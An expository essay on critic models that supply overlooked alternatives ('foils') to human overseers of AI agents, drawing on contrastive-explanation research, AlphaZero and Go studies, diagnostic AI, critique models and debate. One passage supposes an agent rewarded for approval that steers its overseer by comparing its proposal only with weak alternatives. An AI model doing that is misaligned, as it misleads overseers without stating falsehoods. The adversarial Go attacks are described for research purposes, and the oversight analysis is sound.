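# Critic models that propose alternatives a human overseer could not think of

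## What a foil is and why an overseer may need one supplied

A contrastive explanation explains why one thing happened rather than another. The idea comes from philosophy and psychology. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, adopted it because people who ask a machine "why did you do that?" usually have some other course of action in mind.

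The idea also applies to the oversight of AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that has chosen or proposed an action, such as changing a patient's treatment or running a command on a server, and the overseer is the person who must approve, refuse or change that action. When the overseer knows less about the task than the agent does, she relies on the agent's explanation, and how useful it is to her depends on the alternative it compares the action with. A critic is a model, run separately from the agent, that is meant to challenge the agent's action. One hope is that critics could supply the alternative that the overseer would never have thought of and that the agent had no reason to mention.

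### Why P rather than Q

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation. The first finding it lists is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q, which did not happen, the foil. For an agent's decision, the fact is the action the agent chose and the foil is the alternative that the explanation compares it with.

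The right answer to a why-question depends on the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking may have expected her to leave it closed or to open the window instead, or may have expected Michael to open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. If the foil is turning on the air conditioning, that answer doesn't explain her choice, since being hot would have been a reason to do either.

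Lipton turned this into a rule called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening, so whatever the two cases share is left out. Miller illustrates the rule with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by a simplified list of features, on which a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, the answer has to be the five eyes, because a beetle also has six legs, two wings and no stinger, but only two eyes. If the foil is a bee, which also has five eyes, the answer is the two wings and the missing stinger. If it is a spider, the six legs are enough. Miller works through only the beetle for this picture, but the other answers follow from the same list, and all of them are true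 of the fly.

Miller reports Lipton's argument that a why-question with no specific foil, "why P rather than not-P?", amounts to a request for every cause of P, which is far more than anyone can use. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers Miller cites, disagree that all why-questions have a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and turn to contrasts when something has surprised them. That dispute matters little for oversight, because an overseer who refuses an action gets something else instead, even if only inaction, so she is comparing options whether or not anyone has spelled them out.

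The difference condition concerns the causes of a decision, but an overseer also wants to know its merits. Miller distinguishes explanation, which gives the reasons behind a decision, from justification, which argues that the decision is good. The same contrast often serves both purposes. But if the agent never considered Q, the explanation of "why P rather than Q?" is that Q did not come up, which does not justify choosing P.

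### An example: the corrupted database

In an invented case, a company's database has become corrupted, and an agent proposes to rebuild it from last night's backup. The overseer knows the business better than she knows the servers, and the only alternative she can think of is to leave the database alone. She asks why the agent wants to rebuild it rather than leave it alone. The agent answers that the corrupted records will keep producing wrong results. This answer is true and satisfies Lipton's condition, and she approves the rebuild.

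Suppose a critic reads the same proposal and suggests replaying the transaction log (the database's running record of every change) on a replica, a second copy kept apart from the live system. If that works, the company keeps the changes made since last night, and the live database stays as it is until someone has checked the result.

The agent's answer does not explain why it chose the backup over this foil, just as the six legs did not help with the beetle. Corrupted records are an equally good reason to replay the log. The agent now has to cite a difference between the two. The log may have suffered the same damage, or the replay may take too long. If no difference favours the backup, the overseer was about to lose a day's work because nobody had mentioned the log.

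### Asking the user for a foil

The most direct way to get a foil is to let the user state it. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this for tasks that take a sequence of actions. The system shows the user a plan $\pi$, and she either accepts it or answers with her own plan, $\pi_f$, which the system runs in a simulator. Her plan either fails, because one of its actions is impossible at that point or because it never reaches the goal, or works but costs more, so that $C(I,\pi) < C(I,\pi_f)$, where $C$ adds up the costs of the actions from the starting state $I$.

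Their example is a modified version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must reach a key, and its plan, which has a cost of 20, includes jumping over a skull. A user who proposes moving left through the skull learns that moving left is possible only when there is no skull on the left. A user who proposes attacking the skull learns that attacking when the skull is there costs at least 500. The system gives these answers using concepts the user has specified. To find the missing precondition, it samples states in which the action succeeds and rules out every concept that is absent from any of them, because the action can succeed without that concept. Whatever remains is the likely reason for the failure.

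Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the decision-making algorithm has found the optimal plan, so the user's plan can never be better. They add in a footnote that the system could switch to a foil that is exactly as good. The assumption is reasonable if the aim is to help someone understand a good plan, but an overseer most needs to hear about the cases where her plan is better.

*RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a later system that gives the user's foil more weight. In its example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, plans a response with software support and can enter a partial plan, meaning some actions and their order. If the partial plan cannot work, the system looks for a minimal set of corrections to the chief's understanding that shows why. It also treats the foil as evidence of what the chief wants and suggests revised plans that keep as much of it as possible,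 so the foil can change the outcome. The design makes sense only if the human is an expert, as Valmeekam and colleagues assume.

They also checked whether people raise foils at all. Thirty-five students each chose a plan for a simple logistics problem and then saw the system's suggestion. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it preferred its plan to all others. Valmeekam and colleagues take the 12 as evidence that a non-trivial number of people want contrastive explanations, and expect experts with a stake in the result to want them more. They may be right, but these students had a foil ready because the study had just made them pick one, and most of them still asked the broader question.

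Sometimes the user has a foil in mind but does not state it. Miller suggests that a system might infer it from what would count as abnormal in the situation, or even from gestures and eye gaze. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) describes determining the foil as a challenge for AI systems in general, but offers a solution for formal argumentation, where a program stores a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. In an example adapted from software that helps the Dutch police spot fraudulent web shops, the argument that a shop is fraudulent conflicts with, for instance, an argument based on the complainant having withdrawn the complaint. The program can use such conflicts to make an unstated foil explicit because someone has already entered the arguments.

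None of these methods helps the overseer of the database. She can state only the alternatives she has in mind, and software that infers her intentions can recover only those. She does not know that replaying the log is an option, and she would still not know after a flawless answer to "why not leave it alone?"

### Predicting what the user would have chosen

A system can also work out a foil without asking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the AI's recommendation with the choice a typical person would have made. The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, with the explanation that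 many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The foil comes from a second model. For a character $x$ and an exercise $y$, a function $g(x,y)$ records how well the two match in intensity, goals and preferences, and a weighted sum of those entries gives the exercise a score. The researchers learned one set of weights from the rankings of a kinesiology expert and another, $w_h$, from the unaided choices of laypeople. The expert weights pick the fact, at least when the AI is right. The foil is then

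$$y_{\text{foil}} = \arg\max_{y \neq y_{\text{fact}}} \; w_h^{\top} g(x,y),$$

or in words, the exercise that the laypeople's weights rank highest once the expert's choice is out of the running. It is the most likely wrong answer. The system then finds the features on which fact and foil differ under the expert weights, and a language model turns those differences into prose.

In the experiment, 628 people recruited online did five exercise tasks alone, then fourteen under one of five conditions, then five more alone. "Unilateral" explanations, the usual kind, list only the reasons for the recommendation. In one contrastive condition, the participants chose first, and their own choice served as the foil. The simulated AI was wrong on four of the fourteen tasks. In the table below, learning is the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for the first five, and overreliance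 is the share of answers that followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Condition | Learning | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |

People learned significantly more from the predicted foil than from unilateral explanations, though the difference was modest. The advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise from their list was still a fairly sensible suggestion, which may have narrowed the gap. They measured learning right after the session, so whether it lasts is unknown.

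The overreliance column matters more for oversight, and its values hardly change. On the tasks where the AI was wrong, participants with AI support got 14% right, against 29% for people who did the same tasks without it. Earlier studies had found that a second suggestion can make people less likely to follow a bad recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why theirs did not. To make the AI's errors believable, they had it recommend the most likely human mistake, so the foil became the second most likely one. Participants were comparing two wrong answers and chose the better one. The study leaves open whether overreliance would fall if the foil were better than the fact, and using a critic raises more or less the same question.

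This limit comes from the method itself, because even an accurate model of human choices returns something that people already choose. That is enough to correct a misconception. It can even show an individual something new, if the model has learned from people who know more than she does. Buçinca and colleagues suggest taking the foil from clinical guidelines where these exist, and a model trained on the decisions of database administrators might well propose replaying the log. But the model cannot go beyond its record of human choices, and an overseer most needs help where the agent has gone beyond that record. It also matters that the participants picked from a fixed menu of seven exercises that included the best one, so they could always see it, even though they may have misjudged it.

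### Leaving the choice to the agent

The agent knows the most about the options, so it is the obvious candidate to supply a foil, but it may also have the most to gain from a weak one. Miller notes that the person explaining and the person listening can have different goals, and that when an explanation is meant to create trust, persuasiveness may take priority over truth. If training has rewarded an agent for getting its proposals approved, comparing them with weak alternatives is an easy way to earn that reward. The agent can do this without saying anything false. In the database example, it could have brought up "leave it alone" unprompted, and everything it said about the corrupted records would still be correct.

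Work on text classifiers offers a limited analogy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine classifiers in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor then assigns a label from those words alone. People naturally read the highlight as the reason for the label. But the selector can in effect determine the label from one passage, then highlight a different passage that looks sensible to a reader and leads the predictor to the same label. In a related experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to recover a classifier's decision using only the positions of the highlighted words. For one classifier they succeeded 59.7% of the time on a two-way sentiment task and 41.4% on a four-way news task, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. They note that this does not prove that the predictor relies on the positions. These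 systems involve no foil and no intention to mislead. The similarity is that a component which controls what the next one sees can largely determine the outcome while passing on material that looks reasonable.

Requiring the agent to list several alternatives would help somewhat, but the agent would still be the one writing the list.

### The argument for a separate critic

The remaining option is to give the job to a different model. Buçinca and colleagues mention a design like this, in which one conversational agent argues for the AI's choice, another argues for the choice predicted by a model of the human, and the user decides which is more compelling. A critic would look for the best option, whether or not a human was predicted to choose it.

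Experiments on debate use much the same arrangement. Two models argue against each other before a judge, a person or weaker model that stands in for the overseer and decides after reading the arguments. These experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone before the judge. An overseer who hears only from the agent is roughly in the position of a judge in a consultancy, and adding a critic moves her closer to debate. The match is loose because someone may have fixed the two answers in a debate beforehand, whereas the critic has to find its own answer.

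The case for a critic can be set out as six premises.

1. When the agent's action is not the best one available, the critic can find a better one.
2. The critic puts forward an alternative, and does not stop at pointing out a flaw.
3. The critic's reward favours the strongest alternative, and not just any alternative that sounds good.
4. The overseer can judge the alternative once she sees it, although she could not have produced it.
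5. The critic is independent of the agent: the two do not act together against the overseer's interest, and they do not make the same errors because they are alike.
6. The alternatives are few enough for the overseer to weigh.

**Thus:** an overseer who has a critic will see the alternative that matters, and will be able to act on it.

The conclusion is strong and needs all six. The weaker claim that a critic can help without finding the best option would need fewer. If the overseer's only foil is leaving the database alone, almost any workable suggestion improves on it, so even the second-best or third-best option helps her. But the weaker claim still depends heavily on her ability to judge suggestions, because a critic can also leave her worse off. Suppose the transaction log contains the fault that corrupted the database. Then restoring the backup was the right choice, and the critic's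 suggestion to replay the log has led her to reject it. Someone who had never thought of replaying the log is unlikely to know how to check whether the log is sound.

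## Alternatives an overseer cannot think of

The first premise is that a critic can find a better action whenever the agent's action is not the best one available. How hard that is depends on why the agent did not propose the better action. If the agent found it but withheld it, a critic of equal ability is enough, provided it reports what it finds. If the agent missed it too, the critic has to find an action that a system more expert than the overseer missed. Most of the evidence addresses the easier-to-study question of whether machines find good options that skilled people miss, and whether those people can then use them.

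### Overlooked, misjudged or never conceived

The overseer of the corrupted database could miss the transaction log in several ways. She may have replayed such a log before but fail to think of it today. She may think of it but rule it out because she believes a replay takes days when it takes an hour. Or she may not know that databases keep a log.

She needs different help in each case. If she overlooked the log, a reminder is enough. If she misjudged it, she needs evidence about how long a replay takes, because she has already rejected the log and a reminder would not help. If she has no concept of a log, someone has to explain what one is before she can understand the suggestion.

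In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four grandmasters chess positions in which AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had found an unusual plan. In one position, a grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero but missed a quiet queen move in the plan. The player had concentrated on making a different pawn advance work and wrote of the queen move, "It didn't occur to me." In a later puzzle, the same grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black had a rook move that seemed to keep Black's extra material. In AlphaZero's line, the rook is badly placed on its new square, and White keeps pushing the pawn.

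The study's closest example of a missing concept is a plan in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop without getting an immediate attack. The plan works only if White first provokes a small weakness in Black's pawns. The grandmaster played a natural developing move instead. Schut and colleagues say that players know the elements of such plans from other contexts, and that the novelty lies in combining them. The grandmaster could also see that the right move was available, because the rules of chess fix the legal moves, but lacked a reason to take it seriously.

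### What decision theory means by unawareness

Economists use the word "unawareness" only for cases like that of the overseer who has never heard of the log. The option does not occur to her at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely or bad.

The usual model of uncertainty starts with a list of possible states of the world and assigns probabilities to sets of those states. If someone has never thought of replaying a log, her list has no states in which the replay works or fails, so she can't assign a probability to either outcome. This is different from assigning a probability of zero, which she could do only after considering the replay, and which no later evidence could raise under Bayes' rule. Yet someone who hears about the log for the first time may decide within a minute that replaying it is probably the best choice. The standard method of finding a person's probability by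 seeing which bets she would accept also fails here, because offering her a bet on the replay means telling her about it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that the usual model cannot represent her situation. Write $K(E)$ for the states in which a person knows that $E$ is true, $U(E)$ for those in which she is unaware of $E$, and $\Omega$ for the set of all states. They assume that someone unaware of $E$ neither knows $E$ nor knows that she doesn't know it. They also assume that she is unaware of her own unawareness of $E$, and that nobody ever knows "I am unaware of $E$" about a particular $E$, so that $K(U(E))$ is empty. Then

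$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing.$$

The last step assumes only that she always knows trivial truths, such as that one of the possible states is the actual one, so there is nothing she is unaware of. To model unawareness, a theory has to let the list of states differ between people or grow.

Karni and Vierø worked out how beliefs might change when the list grows, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). In their theory a state specifies what each available action would lead to. If the overseer is considering the backup and leaving the database alone, and either can go well or badly, she has four states. When the critic mentions the log, each of the four splits in two, depending on whether the replay would work. Karni and Vierø's condition is that her old beliefs keep their proportions:

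$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')} = \frac{\hat{\pi}(E_s)}{\hat{\pi}(E_{s'})},$$

where $\pi$ is her old probability, $\hat{\pi}$ is her new one, and $E_s$ is the pair of new states that the old state $s$ has split into. If she thought the backup nine times as likely to be sound as damaged, she still does. The condition is silent on how likely the replay is to work, and her old beliefs don't settle that either. She has to get the number from the critic's argument or from a test.

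She can still suspect that she has missed something. In later work, Karni and Vierø let a person assign a probability to meeting an outcome she cannot yet describe. Such a suspicion is a good reason to consult a critic, but she can't decide from it whether to refuse this particular rebuild.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the chess study, describes a search for ideas that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. The researchers began with games that AlphaZero played against itself. They kept the positions in which the final program and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training preferred different moves, since those differences reflected something the program had learned late in training.

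For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from its own search, so the method itself uses a fact and a foil. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the activations inside the network $t$ moves into the better and the worse line. A concept is then the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

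In other words, they looked for the simplest direction in the network along which the better line scores at least as high as the worse one at every step. (Read literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the inequality presumably needs a margin.)

The next two filters removed most of the candidates. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that a learner could pick up from examples, so they trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it improved on new positions. The learner had to be a version that rarely agreed with the final program on those positions, and this requirement alone removed 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns in AlphaZero's games did not consistently capture the concept better than those in grandmasters' games. For the puzzles, they also discarded positions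 where AlphaZero's evaluation looked unreliable.

The four grandmasters included former and current world champions. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues report that they asked each player to spend two hours solving puzzles on three or four concepts, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and two hours on new puzzles. The players got no explanation in words and no hint about which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed that the reasoning was wrong.

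| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The 2025 table prints 7 of 15 for the last entry, but its percentages fit 7 of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for those counts, so the gain is less certain than the reported figure suggests, though it is probably still more than luck.

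It is less clear whether the players learned the concepts. No one took the second test without the lesson, which may have only taught players to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They also found that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the second test but played something else. On those puzzles, the players considered the move but misjudged it, and seeing more of AlphaZero's moves might not have changed that.

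Unlike AlphaZero, a critic built on a language model can put its reasons into words, but those reasons may not be worth much. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed eight language models chess boards that follow either a strong move or a weaker alternative, and asked for features that distinguish the two groups. A feature such as "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the boards shown but have nothing to do with who is winning, so they tested every feature on new boards. These included near-copies of the strong-move boards in which the advantage had just been lost. They scored each feature by its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

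When Press and Golubev asked models for features directly, the best model averaged 17.3%, and Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest, averaged 3.1%. Fable 5 reached 29.6% with a method that first collects features more common in winning positions than in losing ones and then selects from the collection. The models mostly failed at direct prompting even though a chess engine had supplied both the good move and the foil, and they only had to identify the difference between them.

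### Go professionals after 2016

Professional players of the board game Go have had years with superhuman programs, compared with the hour the grandmasters had with AlphaZero's ideas. These programs became available soon after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much lower the chance of winning was after each move than after the program's own choice. The quality of play changed comparatively little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

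To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move came earlier in the game. In a regression that adjusts for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves before superhuman programs were on average 0.61 percentage points of winning chance worse than familiar moves. Afterwards they were still worse, but by only 0.09 points, even though familiar moves had also improved by about 0.60 points.

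There is decent evidence that players learned something general and did not just memorise the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the study compares periods and has no group of professionals who went without the programs. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty itself improved the play. The grading is somewhat circular too, since people who study with Go programs may come to play in a style that another Go program rates highly, even when they choose a different move.

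### A strategy that beats superhuman programs

The grandmasters and the Go professionals learned from a machine stronger than they were. A critic may have to find what the machine itself has missed, and Go provides evidence on that too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to defeat particular Go programs, including KataGo. In one strategy, the attacker builds a small group and lets the victim surround it with a closed loop of stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. The victim may still seem to have room to escape when it has already lost the whole loop.

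A person could copy this strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at settings where even top professionals normally lose. The same researcher won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. The strategy is easier to pass on than AlphaZero's chess concepts because it fits into a few sentences.

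KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attacker too, but another new attacker beat the May 2024 version. The shapes in these later attacks are all easy for a human to handle correctly.

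This is the most direct evidence from games for the first premise, because the expert system had the blind spot and another model found it. It also means that an agent's general strength is a poor guide to whether a particular action is sound. But an attacker is not quite a critic, because it shows that KataGo's play loses without naming the move that would have saved the ring. A competent player can supply that move, but the database overseer could not supply an alternative if the critic showed her only that the rebuild would fail.

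### Lists of possible diagnoses

Medicine is closer to ordinary oversight. When doctors make a differential diagnosis, they list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and nobody considers a disease that is missing from the list. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model called AMIE could improve these lists. They used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a confirmed diagnosis, and recruited 20 general internists with an average of 11.5 years' experience.

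Two doctors read each case. Each first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised the list with internet searches and reference works, while the other could also question AMIE. Specialists who had the full case report judged the lists without knowing where they came from.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis in first place | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
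| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors using AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and lost it in 11, while doctors using search added it in 37 and lost it in 12. The AMIE group happened to start from weaker lists, so its net gain, about 20 percentage points compared with 8 for the search group, is larger than it appears in the table. Revising took about seven minutes in both groups.

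Doctors using AMIE listed the right disease more often than doctors using search, but were hardly more likely to rank it first. Their lists were also worse than those AMIE produced alone. McDuff and colleagues suggest that the doctors' filtering of AMIE's suggestions could explain this gap, and they point to a tendency to stay with one's first list and to uncertainty about when to trust the model. The doctors also noticed that their follow-up questions could mislead AMIE. Filtering can remove things a model has invented, but here it seems to have lost more correct diagnoses than it saved.

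AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, and newer models cover more of the possibilities. In the 2025 paper *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions covered 76.1% of the instructive diagnoses in 67 hard cases with gastrointestinal symptoms, compared with 45.5% for gastroenterologists who could use search engines and other references. The comparison does not show what doctors would do with the model's list.

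*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a June 2026 study of hospital records for acute poisoning, suggests that ranking alternatives is still harder for models than listing them. DeepSeek's lists of alternatives earned nearly perfect marks, but physicians were significantly better than the models at stating the current diagnosis, and GPT-5.1 tended to include the right answer in its list without putting it first. If critics have the same weakness, a short list might help an overseer more than a critic's top choice alone, provided she can choose well from it.

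### What carries over from games

All of the research on chess and Go depends on games having undisputed results. AlphaZero learned from millions of results, Shin and colleagues could grade every move by its chance of winning, and Schut and colleagues could discard puzzles where the program's judgement seemed unreliable. Some decisions by AI agents can be checked almost as clearly. The company can replay the log on a replica and see whether the records come out right, and a programmer can run tests on a proposed code change. But a doctor sees only how the chosen treatment turned out, not how the other would have. A developer who wants to train a critic to find better treatments therefore has no supply of clear wins and losses, and may have to rely on human opinions about which suggestion looks better.

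Chess has a fixed set of legal moves, all known to the players, so the grandmasters' gains show that people can learn to value options they could already see. The overseer of the database has no such set. The agent could restore the backup, replay the log, repair only the damaged tables or wait for the supplier's engineers, and she has no rulebook to check whether that list is complete. She also can't reject impossible suggestions at once, as a chess player can.

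Often, though, the option an overseer misses is routine to someone else, as replaying a log is to database administrators. A critic then only has to recall the option and recognise that it applies, and the medical results suggest that language models are good at this. Finding an option that nobody has thought of is much harder, and the clearest evidence that machines can do it comes from games. The first premise is therefore more secure when other people already know the option than when the overseer's whole profession has missed it.

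The people in these studies were also unusually well equipped to use the suggestions they received. Unlike a weak player choosing between rival chess advisers, a grandmaster can calculate AlphaZero's line to the end. The doctors had probably heard of most of the diseases AMIE listed. Even so, the grandmasters solved fewer than half of the new puzzles after studying the answers to earlier ones.

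## Pointing out a flaw and proposing an alternative

A critic that can find a better action may still not mention it. Most research on critic models has trained them to find faults, which a model can do well without ever naming another option. The second premise is that the critic says what is wrong with an action and also offers a foil, which is something else the overseer could do.

### What each contributes to a decision

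Suppose the overseer can put a rough value $V$ on each option, and let $A$ be the set of other options she has in mind, including doing nothing. She should refuse the agent's action $P$ if

$$\max_{Q \in A} V(Q) > V(P).$$

A critique lowers her estimate of $V(P)$, whereas a foil adds a member to $A$.

Suppose the overseer of the corrupted database believes that if it is left alone, staff will spend fifty hours correcting wrong results, and that restoring last night's backup would take almost no staff time. A critic points out that the restore will erase today's orders, which staff would need ten hours to enter again. This is true and useful, but ten hours is much less than fifty, so she should still approve the restore. If she refuses whenever a critic finds a real flaw, the database will stay corrupted, because every repair has some flaw. But if the critic adds that replaying the transaction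 log would take two hours and keep the orders, she should refuse the restore.

An agent's action can also be the wrong choice without having any apparent flaw. Suppose nobody has entered anything since last night, and the rebuild will work but take until morning, which is normal for a database of that size. A critic checks every step and finds nothing wrong, although repairing the two damaged tables would take ten minutes. Someone who thinks that every repair takes all night would accept the long wait as unavoidable, and would only see it as a flaw after learning of a quicker way. Many flaws are like this, so a critic may have to find the better option before it can identify what is wrong with the agent's.

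A critique alone is enough when the flaw makes the proposed action worse than an alternative the overseer already has in mind. For example, if the backup file is damaged, she should refuse to restore the database from it, even if her only other idea is to leave the database alone.

### What critique experiments measured

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People then listed as many faults in a summary as they could find, and those who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more. In summaries that the model itself had written, people found a fault in 54% without the critiques and 78% with them.

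Finding more faults is no improvement if people accept whatever the model objects to. To check this, the researchers had some of the summary writers plant a hard-to-spot flaw and record it. Readers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and readers without them 27%. The writers also judged the other faults that readers reported, and considered about the same share valid in both groups (71% with critiques, 73% without). CriticGPT, a later OpenAI critic for code, caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did.

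The biggest increase was in minor faults, but readers with critiques also found more of the serious ones. They gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without critiques. The lower mark may well be fairer, but readers in this part of the study did not have to find a better summary. No one can decide from the mark alone whether to reject a summary, since the next one might have just as many faults.

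A model may also detect a flaw without stating it. Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first took the answer that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model criticise both answers and took the one whose critique people considered less serious. If the model could put everything it detected into words, the critiques should work about as well as the scores. For summaries, the scores did better, by about the same margin for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not or cannot express as critiques. They also mention a less worrying possibility, that the scores partly reflect clues such as writing style rather than flaws.

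The gap also appeared in 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. It was reversed for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text. In those two tasks the critique had to include the correct digit or answer, whereas in 3-SAT it only had to name a clause that fails. These are too few tasks to establish a rule, and the difference may have other causes. But 3-SAT shows how different pointing out a flaw and proposing an alternative can be. Anyone can check that a given clause fails, but knowing this is little help in finding settings that make all the clauses hold.

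### Leaving the alternative to someone else

A critic could point out a flaw and leave the fix to someone else. Saunders and colleagues also tested this by having the model use critiques to rewrite its answers. Large models improved their answers this way, at least when the researchers used the best of several critiques. However, it may have worked even better to have the model write eight revisions without any critique and keep the one it scored highest. The results are noisy, but they suggest that a model can find a better answer without first identifying a flaw.

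In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker one comments on the answer, and the strong one revises it. The weaker model only has to suggest a possible problem, such as a missing condition or incomplete reasoning, and doesn't have to know the right answer.

With one attempt per question, the strong model's score rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on tasks that test whether a model follows detailed instructions. On sixty competition mathematics problems, another pair of models went from 43 correct answers to 45.

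It isn't clear that the critiques caused the improvement. Jin and colleagues did not include a condition in which the strong model revised its answer without any comment, and a second look may help by itself. They did compare results with and without critiques in a test where the strong model had sixteen attempts and needed only one to succeed. On the instruction tasks, it succeeded 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. It also succeeded 88.0% of the time with critiques that the researchers had selected, where possible, for having turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Since even those critiques helped, most of the gain probably came from revising. The content of the critiques mattered more on the science questions, where the model succeeded 83.8% of the time without critiques, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with harmful ones.

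This arrangement relies on the strong model to use the criticism well. In the database case, the agent would again choose which alternative to propose. If an agent rewarded in training for getting approval is told that the restore will erase today's orders, it could offer to export the orders first and re-enter them afterwards. That would answer the criticism, but the overseer still would not know about the log.

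### Debates in which the answers are fixed beforehand

Debate looks like a natural way to produce foils, because the judge usually sees two answers. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the debaters have to find those answers. Two models each state an answer to a question, then take turns arguing until a human judge picks the winner. The models may choose any answer, and both may choose the same one. The proposal also covers actions, with one debate for each action.

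Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob replies with Bali. The judge may not have thought of Bali, but she only needs to be able to say which of the two she prefers. If both models play perfectly, Alice can win only by naming the best destination, because Bob would beat anything less. In symbols, she needs an answer $x$ for which

$$\forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

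where $q$ is the question, $y$ is whatever Bob replies, and $H$ is the judge's verdict, which equals 1 when Alice wins. There may be thousands of destinations, but the judge compares only two, and the models do the searching.

Alice can then object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because abandoning Alaska would concede that Bali was the better answer. Each side therefore has one chance to name an alternative, at the beginning, and the rest of the debate consists of criticism and replies.

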